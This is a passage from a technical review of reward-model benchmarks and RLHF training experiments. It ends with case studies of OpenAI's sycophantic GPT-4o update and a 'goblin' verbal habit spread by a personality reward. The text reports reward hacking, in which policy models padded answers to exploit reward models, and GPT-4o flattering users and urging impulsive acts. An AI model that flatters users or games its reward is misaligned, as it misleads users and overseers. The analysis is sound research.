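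Two people checked each ranking, and it stayed in the benchmark only if both considered it valid. They agreed in 89% of cases (kappa 0.57). This is much more human checking than in RMGAP. However, judging whether a finished ranking looks valid is easier than producing one, and people may accept a plausible ranking that they wouldn't have chosen. The benchmark has 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

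GPT-4.1 scored 82.5% on RABench, RewardAnything 81.9% and DeepSeek-V3 80.7%. The best ordinary scalar model, FsfairX, scored 71.4%, and Skywork v0.2 scored 63.0%. On tone alone, RewardAnything led with 82.2% and FsfairX scored 76.1%.

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 helped to produce the test's labels, which gave the leading models an advantage. RewardAnything learned from about 4,000 rankings that Yu and colleagues labelled by a similar method, without human checks. Its score therefore partly measures how well it learned the preferences of the language models that labelled the test.

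RewardAnything compares less favourably on PrincipleBench, whose labels come from people. It scored 73.5%, 16 points lower than the Bradley-Terry model that is given no criterion. The rule about answer order explains part of the gap. On JudgeBench, the rule lowered RewardAnything's score by about 8.5 points compared with averaging its accuracy over the two orders, and adding the same amount here would raise its score to 82%. The two benchmarks use different criteria and prompts, but the result is reason to doubt that a model that agrees with a panel of language models will also agree with people.

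Still, stating the criterion improves accuracy on RABench. When Yu and colleagues trained and ran RewardAnything without any criteria, its accuracy fell from 81.9% to 67.4%. It still got most pairs right, probably because some of the ten language models write better answers than others whatever the instruction.

Yu and colleagues also used RM-Bench's hard pairs to test how the wording of a criterion affects the result. RewardAnything scored 82.5% when told to judge only by correctness and 81.6% when told to consider length only between equally correct answers. It did noticeably worse when told that length and correctness were equally important. Simply listing two aims, accuracy and detail, worked less well than the vague statement "Good responses are preferred". The best instructions ranked the aims and explained how to settle conflicts between them.

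That is sensible advice for anyone writing criteria, but the experiment gives the clearest instructions an unfair advantage. Under one of them, a correct, concise answer is always better than an incorrect, detailed one, which is how RM-Bench labels its hard pairs. On questions of taste, no rule can settle every conflict correctly unless readers share the same priorities.

### Finding what matters in a user's profile

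Users don't usually state a single criterion for each request. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave reward models a long description of a user and tested whether they could find the relevant part. It combined 18 value profiles with 16 style profiles. The value profiles come from respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs about subjects such as religion and family. Each style profile specifies whether the user prefers answers that are verbose or concise, easy or difficult, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold.

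GPT-4o wrote answers that expressed opposite values and then rewrote them in different styles. Combining 288 users with 24 conversations, four kinds of style and six kinds of comparison gives 165,888 preference pairs. In four of the six kinds of comparison, the answers express different values, and the user's values normally determine the right choice. In the other two, the answers differ only in style.

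The best model's accuracy was 42% with no profile, about 75% with the full profile of around 200 statements about values and four about style, and over 99% with only the relevant statements. Ghate and colleagues conclude that models have trouble picking out the relevant statements. They are probably right, but the 25-point gap depends partly on the benchmark, which includes only conversations on which GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when given just the relevant statements. This filter removed the cases where even a clear preference is hard to apply.

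Accuracy was about 3 points lower for warmth than for the other styles. Without a profile, the models tended to favour cold answers that were difficult to read. Most also preferred verbose answers, although Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred concise ones. Verbose answers in this benchmark average 218 words and concise ones 49.

When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, the six models chose the style match more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. The margin was largest for a Skywork scalar model, at about 47 points. The researchers call this a bias towards style over substance, and it held when they gave the models equal numbers of statements about values and style. But the profile in this test didn't specify which mattered more, so a model that followed the style preference hadn't ignored any instruction. The finding shows what these models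 do by default, and researchers would have to ask users whether that default is a mistake.

Human validators judged 98.6% of the sampled data valid, checking among other things that an answer expressed the intended value and style. This is good evidence that a "warm" answer reads as warm, but not that a person who likes warm answers would choose it in a conversation about immigration or abortion. The survey respondents never saw the answers, and the researchers assigned style preferences to them.

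### Criteria written after the fact

Jia and colleagues, who analysed the subjective Arena votes, also trained a customizable reward model that takes the user's criteria as input. It picked the answer that fitted the criteria 97.27% of the time, compared with 91.96% for GPT-4.1. The model they had fine-tuned on the votes, which was not given criteria, matched only 62% to 65% of them.

Most of that difference is because GPT-4o wrote the criteria after reading both answers, so they can describe features that only one answer has. Suppose one answer to a request for a birthday message rhymes and the other doesn't. GPT-4o might suggest that a voter who chose the rhyming message wanted "a playful, rhyming style". A reward model that can recognise rhyme will then always pick the message the voter chose, even if the voter chose it because it was shorter or mentioned the recipient's dog.

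So the 97% shows that a reward model can match a description to the text it describes. To predict a vote, a model would need criteria the voter wrote before seeing either answer. Accuracy would then almost certainly be lower, because people can't list everything that will matter to them and sometimes like an answer that breaks their own rules.

RMGAP has a similar weakness, since the model that wrote its prompts was given all four answers. Its prompts are harder to match, though, because they mostly describe a situation and leave the reward model to infer the right style. This may partly explain why the best result on RMGAP's pairs is 70% rather than 97%.

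### What the tests leave to people

Comparing accuracy with and without the criterion shows how much a test depends on it. Each row below also shows who decided which answer was right.

| Test | Source of the criterion | Who decided which answer was right | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrincipleBench | A checklist of faults | Three annotators, unanimously | 89.5% | 91.6% |
| RABench | The researchers | Language models, then two human checkers | 67.4% | 81.9% |
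| RMGAP | Language models that had read the answers | The design of the test | 50% | 70.0% |
| EVALUESTEER | Survey answers and assigned styles | The design of the test | 42% | about 75% |

The PrincipleBench row compares two differently trained scalar models, and the 50% for RMGAP is the score any model would get if it ignored the prompt. Human judgement has the most influence in PrincipleBench, where access to the criterion hardly changes the result. The criterion makes a large difference in RMGAP and EVALUESTEER, but no person chose between the answers in those tests.

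Language models can reliably judge whether a text has a given quality. Checking that a 49-word answer is more concise than a 218-word one doesn't require a panel of readers. Warmth is harder to judge, because a sentence that sounds friendly to one reader may sound insincere to another. If the same kinds of language model write the answers, describe the desired tone and judge the result, they may all apply the same standard of warmth, one that many people don't share. A reward model would then score well by learning that standard.

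A language model's guess can't settle the separate question of whether a reader wants warmth at all. The prompt for RMGAP's safety workshop is based on the assumption that a casual, wordy explanation serves teenagers best, but some would find it patronising and prefer the terse definition. A benchmark could test this by asking people in the situation which qualities they want before they see any answers, then having them choose between answers that differ in those qualities. If their choices often went against their stated wishes, even a reward model that followed every criterion perfectly would often disagree with them.

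## Experiments that train language models on reward models

A reward model's benchmark score is a substitute for an expensive experiment in which researchers train one language model on each reward model and ask people which of the resulting language models they prefer. If the substitute is good, the reward models that agree best with people on fixed pairs should produce the language models that people like best. There are theoretical reasons to expect exceptions, and researchers have found several in training experiments.

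### How a small error grows during training

Suppose readers judge an answer by its quality, q, and slightly dislike padding, while a reward model gives padding a small bonus. Let ℓ be the number of unnecessary words, in hundreds:

value to readers = q − 0.1ℓ

reward = q + 0.2ℓ

Suppose the two answers in an ordinary test pair differ in length by 50 words, and their difference in quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model then disagrees with readers only when the answers are almost equally good, which happens in about 6% of pairs. Its accuracy is therefore about 94%, which would be excellent on any test of subjective quality.

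During training, the policy model can lengthen all its answers, and it can keep doing so even when it can no longer improve their quality.

| Stage of training | Gain in quality | Unnecessary words | Reward | Value to readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Early | 1 | 200 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Later | 1 | 800 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Last | 1 | 1,200 | 3.4 | −0.2 |

The reward rises throughout training, while the value to readers peaks early and ends below its starting point, a pattern called overoptimization. The reward model still gets 94% of ordinary pairs right because none of those pairs contains an answer that is 1,200 words too long.

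Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured curves of this shape at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people for new judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took their place. It labelled the pairs on which the researchers trained smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score, which rose, peaked and fell while the smaller models' scores kept climbing. Two formulas fitted the large model's score:

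best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the answers differ from the original language model's. α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors offset it. Larger reward models and more training pairs gave better results before the decline.

Best-of-N selection causes little drift. Its KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so d, the square root of that divergence, is 1.35 when the developer picks from 16 answers and 2.43 when picking from 1,000. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the score would peak at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. Reinforcement learning can drift much further, so a reward model that works well for picking answers may still be poor for training. However, Gao and colleagues' curves compare a small reward model with a large one, and human readers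 are less consistent than either.

### When a reward model's scores hardly differ

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a language model can learn more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from a less accurate one. Malik and colleagues cite this work as evidence that accuracy isn't all that matters in RLHF.

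In a simple case, one step of reinforcement learning raises or lowers the policy model's preference for an answer in proportion to

p × (r − r̄)

where p is the probability that the policy model writes the answer, r is the answer's score, and r̄ is the average score of the policy model's answers to that prompt. If all the scores are close to the average, the step is tiny, even when their order is perfect.

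Suppose the policy model is equally likely to write any of three answers:

| Answer | Value to readers | Accurate reward model | Less accurate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.2 |

The accurate model orders all three pairs correctly, while the less accurate一one wrongly puts C above B. But one step of the same size raises the probability of A from 33.3% to 33.6% with the accurate model and to 40.3% with the less accurate one. The average value to readers rises from 0.50 to 0.502 and 0.547, respectively.

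More training doesn't fully close the gap if the developer penalises drift from the starting model. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1 in the usual RLHF objective, the best policy writes A only 40% of the time under the accurate reward model, compared with more than 99% under the less accurate one.

Multiplying the accurate model's scores by 30 would solve the problem in this example. In practice, though, a reward model might give gibberish a very low score and all of the policy model's fluent answers nearly the same high score. Multiplying the scores would then also magnify random errors in the small differences between the fluent answers. GRPO makes a similar correction automatically, because it divides each score's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. In the example, one GRPO step raises the value to readers to 0.63 with the accurate model and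 0.62 with the other, so accuracy becomes an advantage again. Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so their spread doesn't affect it.

This problem could be common for subjective qualities. Many benchmarks use answers from different models, but a single policy model's answers to one prompt probably differ less in tone than answers from 20 different models. Tests can also favour reward models that leave small gaps between scores. The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 does this for equally correct answers, so that training doesn't discourage variety. A policy model would learn very little about style from a reward model that gave similar scores to equally correct answers in different styles.

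### Nine reward models and 12,190 human votes

Frick and colleagues trained language models on reward models to find out which less demanding tests predict the results of that training. Their benchmark, PPE, has a human-preference set of 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 language models, with one vote per pair from a Chatbot Arena user. The prompts cover more than 121 languages.

PPE also has a correctness set of 2,555 prompts on general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and following instructions. The researchers took these from five existing benchmarks whose answers a program can check. Each prompt had 32 answers, all from one of four language models. The researchers generally dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, since those are of little use for evaluating a reward model. To measure accuracy, they drew five pairs of one right and one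 wrong answer for each remaining prompt.

Overoptimization can occur even without training. InternLM2-7B-Reward picked from up to 32 answers per prompt by Claude 3 Haiku. Averaged over the five benchmarks, its picks were correct 56.5% of the time at the best number of answers, but 46.2% of the time with all 32. Larger sets were more likely to include a wrong answer that the reward model scored highly.

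The same pattern appears with a deliberately naive scorer that Frick and colleagues included, which favours the longer answer. It matched 59.8% of the human votes, a higher share than three of the nine reward models they later used for training. But when it picked from Llama 3 8B's answers, its share of correct picks peaked at 44.8% and fell to 31.7% when all 32 answers were available.

#### The training experiment

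The researchers started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had it write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Of these prompts, 7,000 came from Chatbot Arena and the rest came from two correctness benchmarks, with PPE's own questions left out. Nine reward models each scored the answers, and the researchers built a separate set of preference pairs from each model's scores. Each pair matched the highest-scored answer to a prompt, as the chosen answer, with a lower-ranked one picked at random, as the rejected answer. The researchers then trained one language model on each set using DPO.

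For six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared the nine trained models with one another and with three untrained Llama models. The researchers used the site's usual method to turn the 12,190 votes into a score for each model.

| Reward model used for training | Arena score | 95% interval | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 1209 |
| Athene 8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 1203 |
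| InternLM2 7B | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 1201 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 1197 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 1185 |
| None (the starting model) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | 1177 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 1171 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 1170 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 1170 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 1170 |

Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, with 340 billion parameters, produced a language model that voters liked no better than the starting model. All nine were popular and scored high on RewardBench. The best result was a modest lead of 38 points over the starting model, which means that voters would prefer the trained model about 55% of the time.

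Style control, which adjusts for length and Markdown, reduces that lead from 38 points to 32, so voters weren't mainly rewarding longer or more heavily formatted answers. They may have preferred better content, a clearer explanation or a more suitable tone, but the scores don't separate these.

#### What predicted the ranking

Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on individual pairs of human-labelled answers best predicted the Arena scores. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation with Arena scores is about 0.71 for this measure and about 0.60 for accuracy on the correctness set.

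These figures are very uncertain because they come from only nine reward models. The 95% interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.93 for human preference and from −0.10 to 0.90 for correctness, so the experiment can't show which set predicts better. Leaving out Athene 70B alone lowers the correlations to about 0.55 and 0.33. Frick and three of his co-authors had helped build the Athene models, although voters couldn't see which model was which.

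Accuracy on the mathematics questions alone correlates at about 0.75 with the Arena scores, slightly more strongly than accuracy on human votes does. The researchers also name mathematics as the most predictive of the five correctness benchmarks. A reward model's ability to tell right from wrong solutions to mathematics problems therefore predicted voters' preferences about as well as its agreement with voters did, which makes the result hard to interpret as evidence about taste.

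The human-preference set also had an advantage, because users of the same website supplied its pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes. With style control, its correlation falls slightly, to about 0.66, while the correlation for correctness hardly changes. The human-preference set therefore probably predicts, in part, a liking for length and formatting.

The correlation between a reward model's ranking of 20 language models and the voters' ranking barely predicted the results of training on that reward model. Skywork Gemma 27B ranked the 20 models almost exactly as voters did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95, but it matched only 56.6% of individual votes, and training on it brought no improvement. DPO trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, so the reward model's average score for each language model is of little use.

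RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with the training results. The researchers chose reward models that already did well on RewardBench, so their scores differed little, and chance could easily have produced the negative sign. The correlation therefore doesn't mean that a high RewardBench score harms training, but it does show that RewardBench would not have helped a developer choose among these leading models.

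Frick and colleagues report that their evaluations reach a correlation of 0.77 with the results. The correlation rises to 0.80 when they score each reward model close to its worst accuracy across kinds of prompt, rather than by its average. They suggest that a policy model exploits whatever its reward model judges badly, which agrees with the theory of overoptimization. But they compared 12 measures across 12 domains, and the best of so many correlations will tend to be too high. With nine reward models, even a useless measure would reach a correlation above 0.67 by chance about once in 40 tries.

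Using DPO also limits the experiment. The pairs depend only on how each reward model ranks the 16 answers, so scores that were too close together would not have hurt a reward model's result. The starting model wrote all the answers before training began, so extreme length and other exaggerated features had little chance to appear. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model may need different qualities for algorithms such as PPO, which use it to score new answers throughout training.

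### RewardBench 2 and the choice of training method

Malik and colleagues tested many more reward models, but used automatic tests instead of human votes. For best-of-N, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each question, and each of 113 reward models picked one. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of their picks across seven tests.

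This correlation is far more reliable than PPE's because it covers so many more reward models. It is also easier to achieve, because RewardBench 2 and best-of-N selection are nearly the same task, in which a reward model must find a good answer among several. Six of the seven tests check facts, mathematics, reasoning, code or compliance with instructions, and an LLM judge scores the seventh. Best-of-N selection did less well in the LitBench study, where readers judged stories.

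Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO and averaged its results over nine tests. The model averaged 54.1 before this training. The table shows six of the 17 reward models.

| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
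| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |

The reward model in the top row was the best of the 17 on RewardBench 2 and at picking answers, but PPO training with it brought almost no improvement. Training with one that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark raised the average from 54.1 to 60.2.

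Two kinds of mismatch seem to be responsible. PPO worked worse when the reward model and the policy model came from different language models, even though Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT both descend from the same base model. It also worked worse when the reward model was trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO, as in the row with only Skywork data. Among the nine reasonably good reward models without either mismatch, RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but PPO results ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7. A very bad reward model, with a benchmark score of 6.1, did reduce the average to 38.0.

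Low reward variance could explain why changing the base model matters so much, since a reward model may give widely different scores to one language model's answers and nearly identical scores to another's. Another possible explanation is that reward models slightly favour answers by the language model they were built from, as Malik and colleagues found. The PPO results don't directly support either explanation. Weakening the penalty on drift, from β = 0.05 to 0.0325, didn't remove the gap.

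The other benchmarks, including PPE's human-preference set, predicted PPO results no better. The three reward models built from Llama matched 63.2% to 63.5% of PPE's votes, among the highest of the 17, and gave PPO results of 54.5 to 56.4. The reward model that gave the best PPO result, 60.7, matched 62.5%. Human-preference accuracy may therefore have predicted Frick and colleagues' results partly because DPO on answers from a single starting model is more forgiving than PPO.

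Malik and colleagues recommend that developers copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own language model, rather than download the reward model itself. Their experiment supports that advice for correctness but provides almost no evidence about style, since few of its outcome measures depend on how an answer reads. For each reward model, they report the best checkpoint found during training, so the results don't show any later decline. A developer training for clarity or warmth would have more trouble finding the best checkpoint, because they would need a panel of readers to compare checkpoints.

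### When readers and GPT-4 disagreed about the trained models

In a study of free-form answers, people and an LLM judge read the output of the same trained models and came to opposite conclusions about one of them. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, used GRPO to train small Qwen2.5 models on open-ended questions, such as those from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They compared four sources of reward:

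- **ROUGE-L** measures the overlap in wording between an answer and a reference answer.
- **BERTScore** compares the meanings of the words in the two texts.
- **GRM-Llama-3B** is a general reward model with 3 billion parameters, trained on about 80,000 of Skywork's preference pairs. It needs no reference answer.
- **PrefBERT**, the researchers' own model, has 150 million parameters. It reads an answer beside a reference answer and predicts a quality rating from 1 to 5, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1.

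GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 5 for factuality, relevance, clarity, conciseness and completeness. Four of the researchers then rated a sample of the answers on the same criteria, with the models' names hidden. The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

| Trained on | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Words per answer | Answers with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
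| GRM-Llama-3B | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 | 67% |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 | 81% |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 | 24% |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 | 22% |
| Nothing (the starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 | 29% |

GPT-4 rated the model trained on GRM-Llama-3B and the one trained on PrefBERT as equally good, but the human raters put the GRM-trained model well below the starting model, mainly because its answers were far too long. After 60 steps of training, its answers were already reaching the 1,024-token limit. Its reward had risen as its answers got longer.

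This is close to the invented example of a length bonus. Other reward models trained on Skywork's data showed only a mild preference for padded answers in controlled pairs. If GRM-Llama-3B had a similar preference, GRPO training was enough to make answers nearly four times as long as the starting model's. The judge rated these answers highly despite explicit instructions to consider conciseness.

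Training on PrefBERT also changed the model's style. The share of answers with Markdown formatting rose from 29% to 81%, and raters often said the formatting made the answers easier to read. Li and colleagues looked at 26 cases in which raters preferred the PrefBERT-trained model to the starting model. Most of the improvement was in tone and fluency or in following instructions, such as a request to explain something in two sentences. The starting model tended to write disconnected sentences that read like search results stitched together. This is some of the most direct evidence that training on a learned reward can improve qualities readers care about, although it comes from few examples.

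The human ratings warrant caution because the raters had developed PrefBERT themselves and could recognize a model that writes 710 words per answer even with the names hidden. The raters also complained that the long answers were incomplete. Answers that reached the token limit may have stopped mid-sentence, so the low ratings of long answers might partly reflect missing endings.

The published figures contain errors too. The PrefBERT-trained model's average human rating was 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5 on the three sets of questions, so the reported overall average of 3.36 can't be right. Li and colleagues describe a sample of 150 prompts, but several of the overall percentages can't come from 150 answers and would fit 82. The main finding still holds, because raters scored the GRM-trained model 0.75 to 1.25 points below the PrefBERT-trained one on every set of questions. The PrefBERT-trained model's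 much smaller lead over the starting model in human ratings is less certain.

Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 and people otherwise agreed. Both rated the PrefBERT-trained model the best of the remaining four small models in the table. But GPT-4 rated the starting model above the two trained on ROUGE-L and BERTScore, while the human raters put it slightly below both.

### Training on yes-or-no criteria

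Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA also tested whether their generative reward model's yes-or-no judgements make a useful reward. They trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO, using the prompts and criteria from the reward model's training data. Qwen3-32B did not receive the criteria, so it had to learn to write answers that would meet whichever criterion was likely to apply.

For comparison, they trained another copy of Qwen3-32B on an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model that had learned from similar data. LLM judges scored the results.

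| Model | MT-Bench | Arena Hard v2 | WildBench | WildBench, creative tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 9.38 | 44.0 | 67.6 | 68.6 |
| Trained on the Bradley-Terry model | 9.45 | 47.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 |
| Trained on yes-or-no criteria | 9.50 | 55.6 | 70.3 | 71.7 |

The differences on MT-Bench are tiny. On Arena Hard v2, where a score of 50 matches OpenAI's o3-mini, the model trained on criteria scores 8 points higher than the Bradley-Terry version, well beyond each model's margin of error of about 1.5 points. It also gained 3 points on WildBench's creative tasks, while the Bradley-Terry version gained nothing.

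The criteria may not have caused the difference. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model that judges criteria reasons in writing. It also has the same base as the policy model, a match that had a large effect in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment.

The reward model trained on criteria scored higher than the Bradley-Terry model on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which test correctness, but lower on PrincipleBench, which includes clarity and repetition and is the benchmark closest to taste. If the LLM judges are right about the trained language models, the reward model trained on criteria was the better one for training, and PrincipleBench ranked the two in the wrong order. If the judges favour answers that readers would find too long, as GPT-4 did with the GRM-trained model, PrincipleBench's ranking could be correct. Having readers compare the two trained models' answers to the creative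 tasks, and counting the words in each answer, would help to decide between these explanations.

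## Reward models in deployed systems

Training experiments usually last days or weeks and involve a few raters. When a company deploys an assistant, millions of people read its answers for months and can notice habits that nobody thought to test. OpenAI has described two such habits that it traced at least partly to its reward signals, and Arena has described a reward model that stands in for voters on its leaderboard. Both organisations wrote about their own products and published little of the underlying data, so outsiders can't check most of the figures.

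### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

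In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two posts on the incident, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second post explained that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

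An invented example shows how this can happen without any change in the primary signal itself. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan:

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Reward from thumbs | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Total, weighted 80:20 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Total, weighted 50:50 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Switching from the first weighting to the second makes training favour flattery instead of the candid answer. A developer who tested each signal separately would get the same results before and after the change.

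OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned clicks into a reward. Users haven't clicked on the new answers generated during training, so something had to predict the clicks, presumably a reward model. A click also differs from a preference pair because the user reacts to one answer without seeing an alternative.

#### Why the tests passed

OpenAI's offline tests, which run on fixed datasets before release, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it.

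The A/B test compared the versions partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of data used for the new reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should earn more of them, so this part of the test couldn't show that thumbs-ups were a poor target. The test also used side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, but these also measure what users like at the time.

OpenAI's expert testers talk with each new model before launch. Some were concerned about a change in the updated model's tone and style, and some said that it "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well to it, and later called the launch the wrong decision.

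The new reward signal may have predicted users' reactions accurately. If so, the conflict was between two human judgements, users' immediate approval and the testers' more considered unease. A reward model could predict that approval perfectly and still train an assistant that made testers uneasy. People in the controlled rewriting experiment were about evenly divided on sycophantic answers, so even a careful panel vote might not have given a clear warning.

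This case shows that a model can pass a developer's tests, please its trial users and still need to be withdrawn within days. It is unclear how much the thumbs data contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison in which it removed them one at a time. OpenAI says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* is more definite and describes the update as tuned on thumbs-ups.

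#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results and other metrics look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some updates early. In its first post, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback, and to let users choose among several default personalities.

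Later events support the case for offering users a choice of personalities. Lambert recounts that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested so intensely that OpenAI restored the old model to paying users within about 24 hours. Many of the protesters evidently valued a personality that OpenAI had been ready to retire, though they were not defending the withdrawn update.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

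One of the personalities OpenAI later offered was "Nerdy", which instructed the model to be playful and undercut pretension. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward meant to encourage this personality filled ChatGPT's answers with mythical creatures.

The first signs appeared in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI examined its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

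The words became much more common with GPT-5.4. In a second analysis, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained part of the difference, since a playful prompt encouraged playful metaphors. But the creature words had also become more common from one model to the next, which made OpenAI suspect the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the model's answers to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

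That figure is the share of datasets, not answers, in which the reward favoured creatures. OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the size of the difference in scores. The smallest possible number is 21 datasets, with creatures favoured in 16. If the reward were unrelated to creatures, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 1.3% of the time, and more often if one picked the most suspicious of several reward signals. By itself, the percentage is modest evidence, but the concentration of goblins in Nerdy responses makes OpenAI's explanation much more convincing.

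#### How the habit spread

OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the playful answers contain a creature word.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the model write such answers more often.
4. OpenAI uses some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them.
5. The resulting model uses the word even more readily.

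A small difference in reward can have a large effect in such a loop. Under the usual RLHF objective, training multiplies the odds of one kind of answer over another by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the gap in reward and β is the weight of the penalty for drift from the starting model. In an invented example, if a creature word adds 0.1 to the score and β is 0.05, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4. A model that mentioned goblins in 1 answer in 1,000 would then mention them in about 7 in 1,000. If the next model learned to imitate those answers and trained on the same reward, it would reach about 52 in 1,000. OpenAI hasn't published its training objective.

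OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without them. If the rate with the instructions tripled from 3% to 9%, for example, the rate without them might triple from 0.03% to 0.09%. There is stronger evidence from GPT-5.5 that the habit had spread. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI found many examples of them in the model's fine-tuning data. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared unusually often in the data, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

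#### The repair and the missing details

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so as a stopgap OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction in full.

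Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell once the personality was gone, but that drop shows the effect of the instructions, not the reward. A proper test of the repair would need a later model trained without the reward and on filtered data, and OpenAI's account does not cover one.

OpenAI also doesn't say what kind of reward signal it used. If it was a reward model trained on people's preferences, the raters may have enjoyed the creatures and the model may have learned their taste. If it was an LLM judge given a description of the Nerdy personality, perhaps nobody preferred the goblins. Lambert writes that public research had left this kind of training largely unexplored as of mid-2026. One of the few public descriptions comes from Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who said in an interview that Claude generates answers and ranks them by how well they fit a list of traits, without any human data.

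OpenAI's comparison also does not establish that the reward favoured creature words themselves, because answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways too. Replacing each goblin with an equally silly metaphor without a creature, then scoring both versions, would test whether the creature words themselves raised the score.

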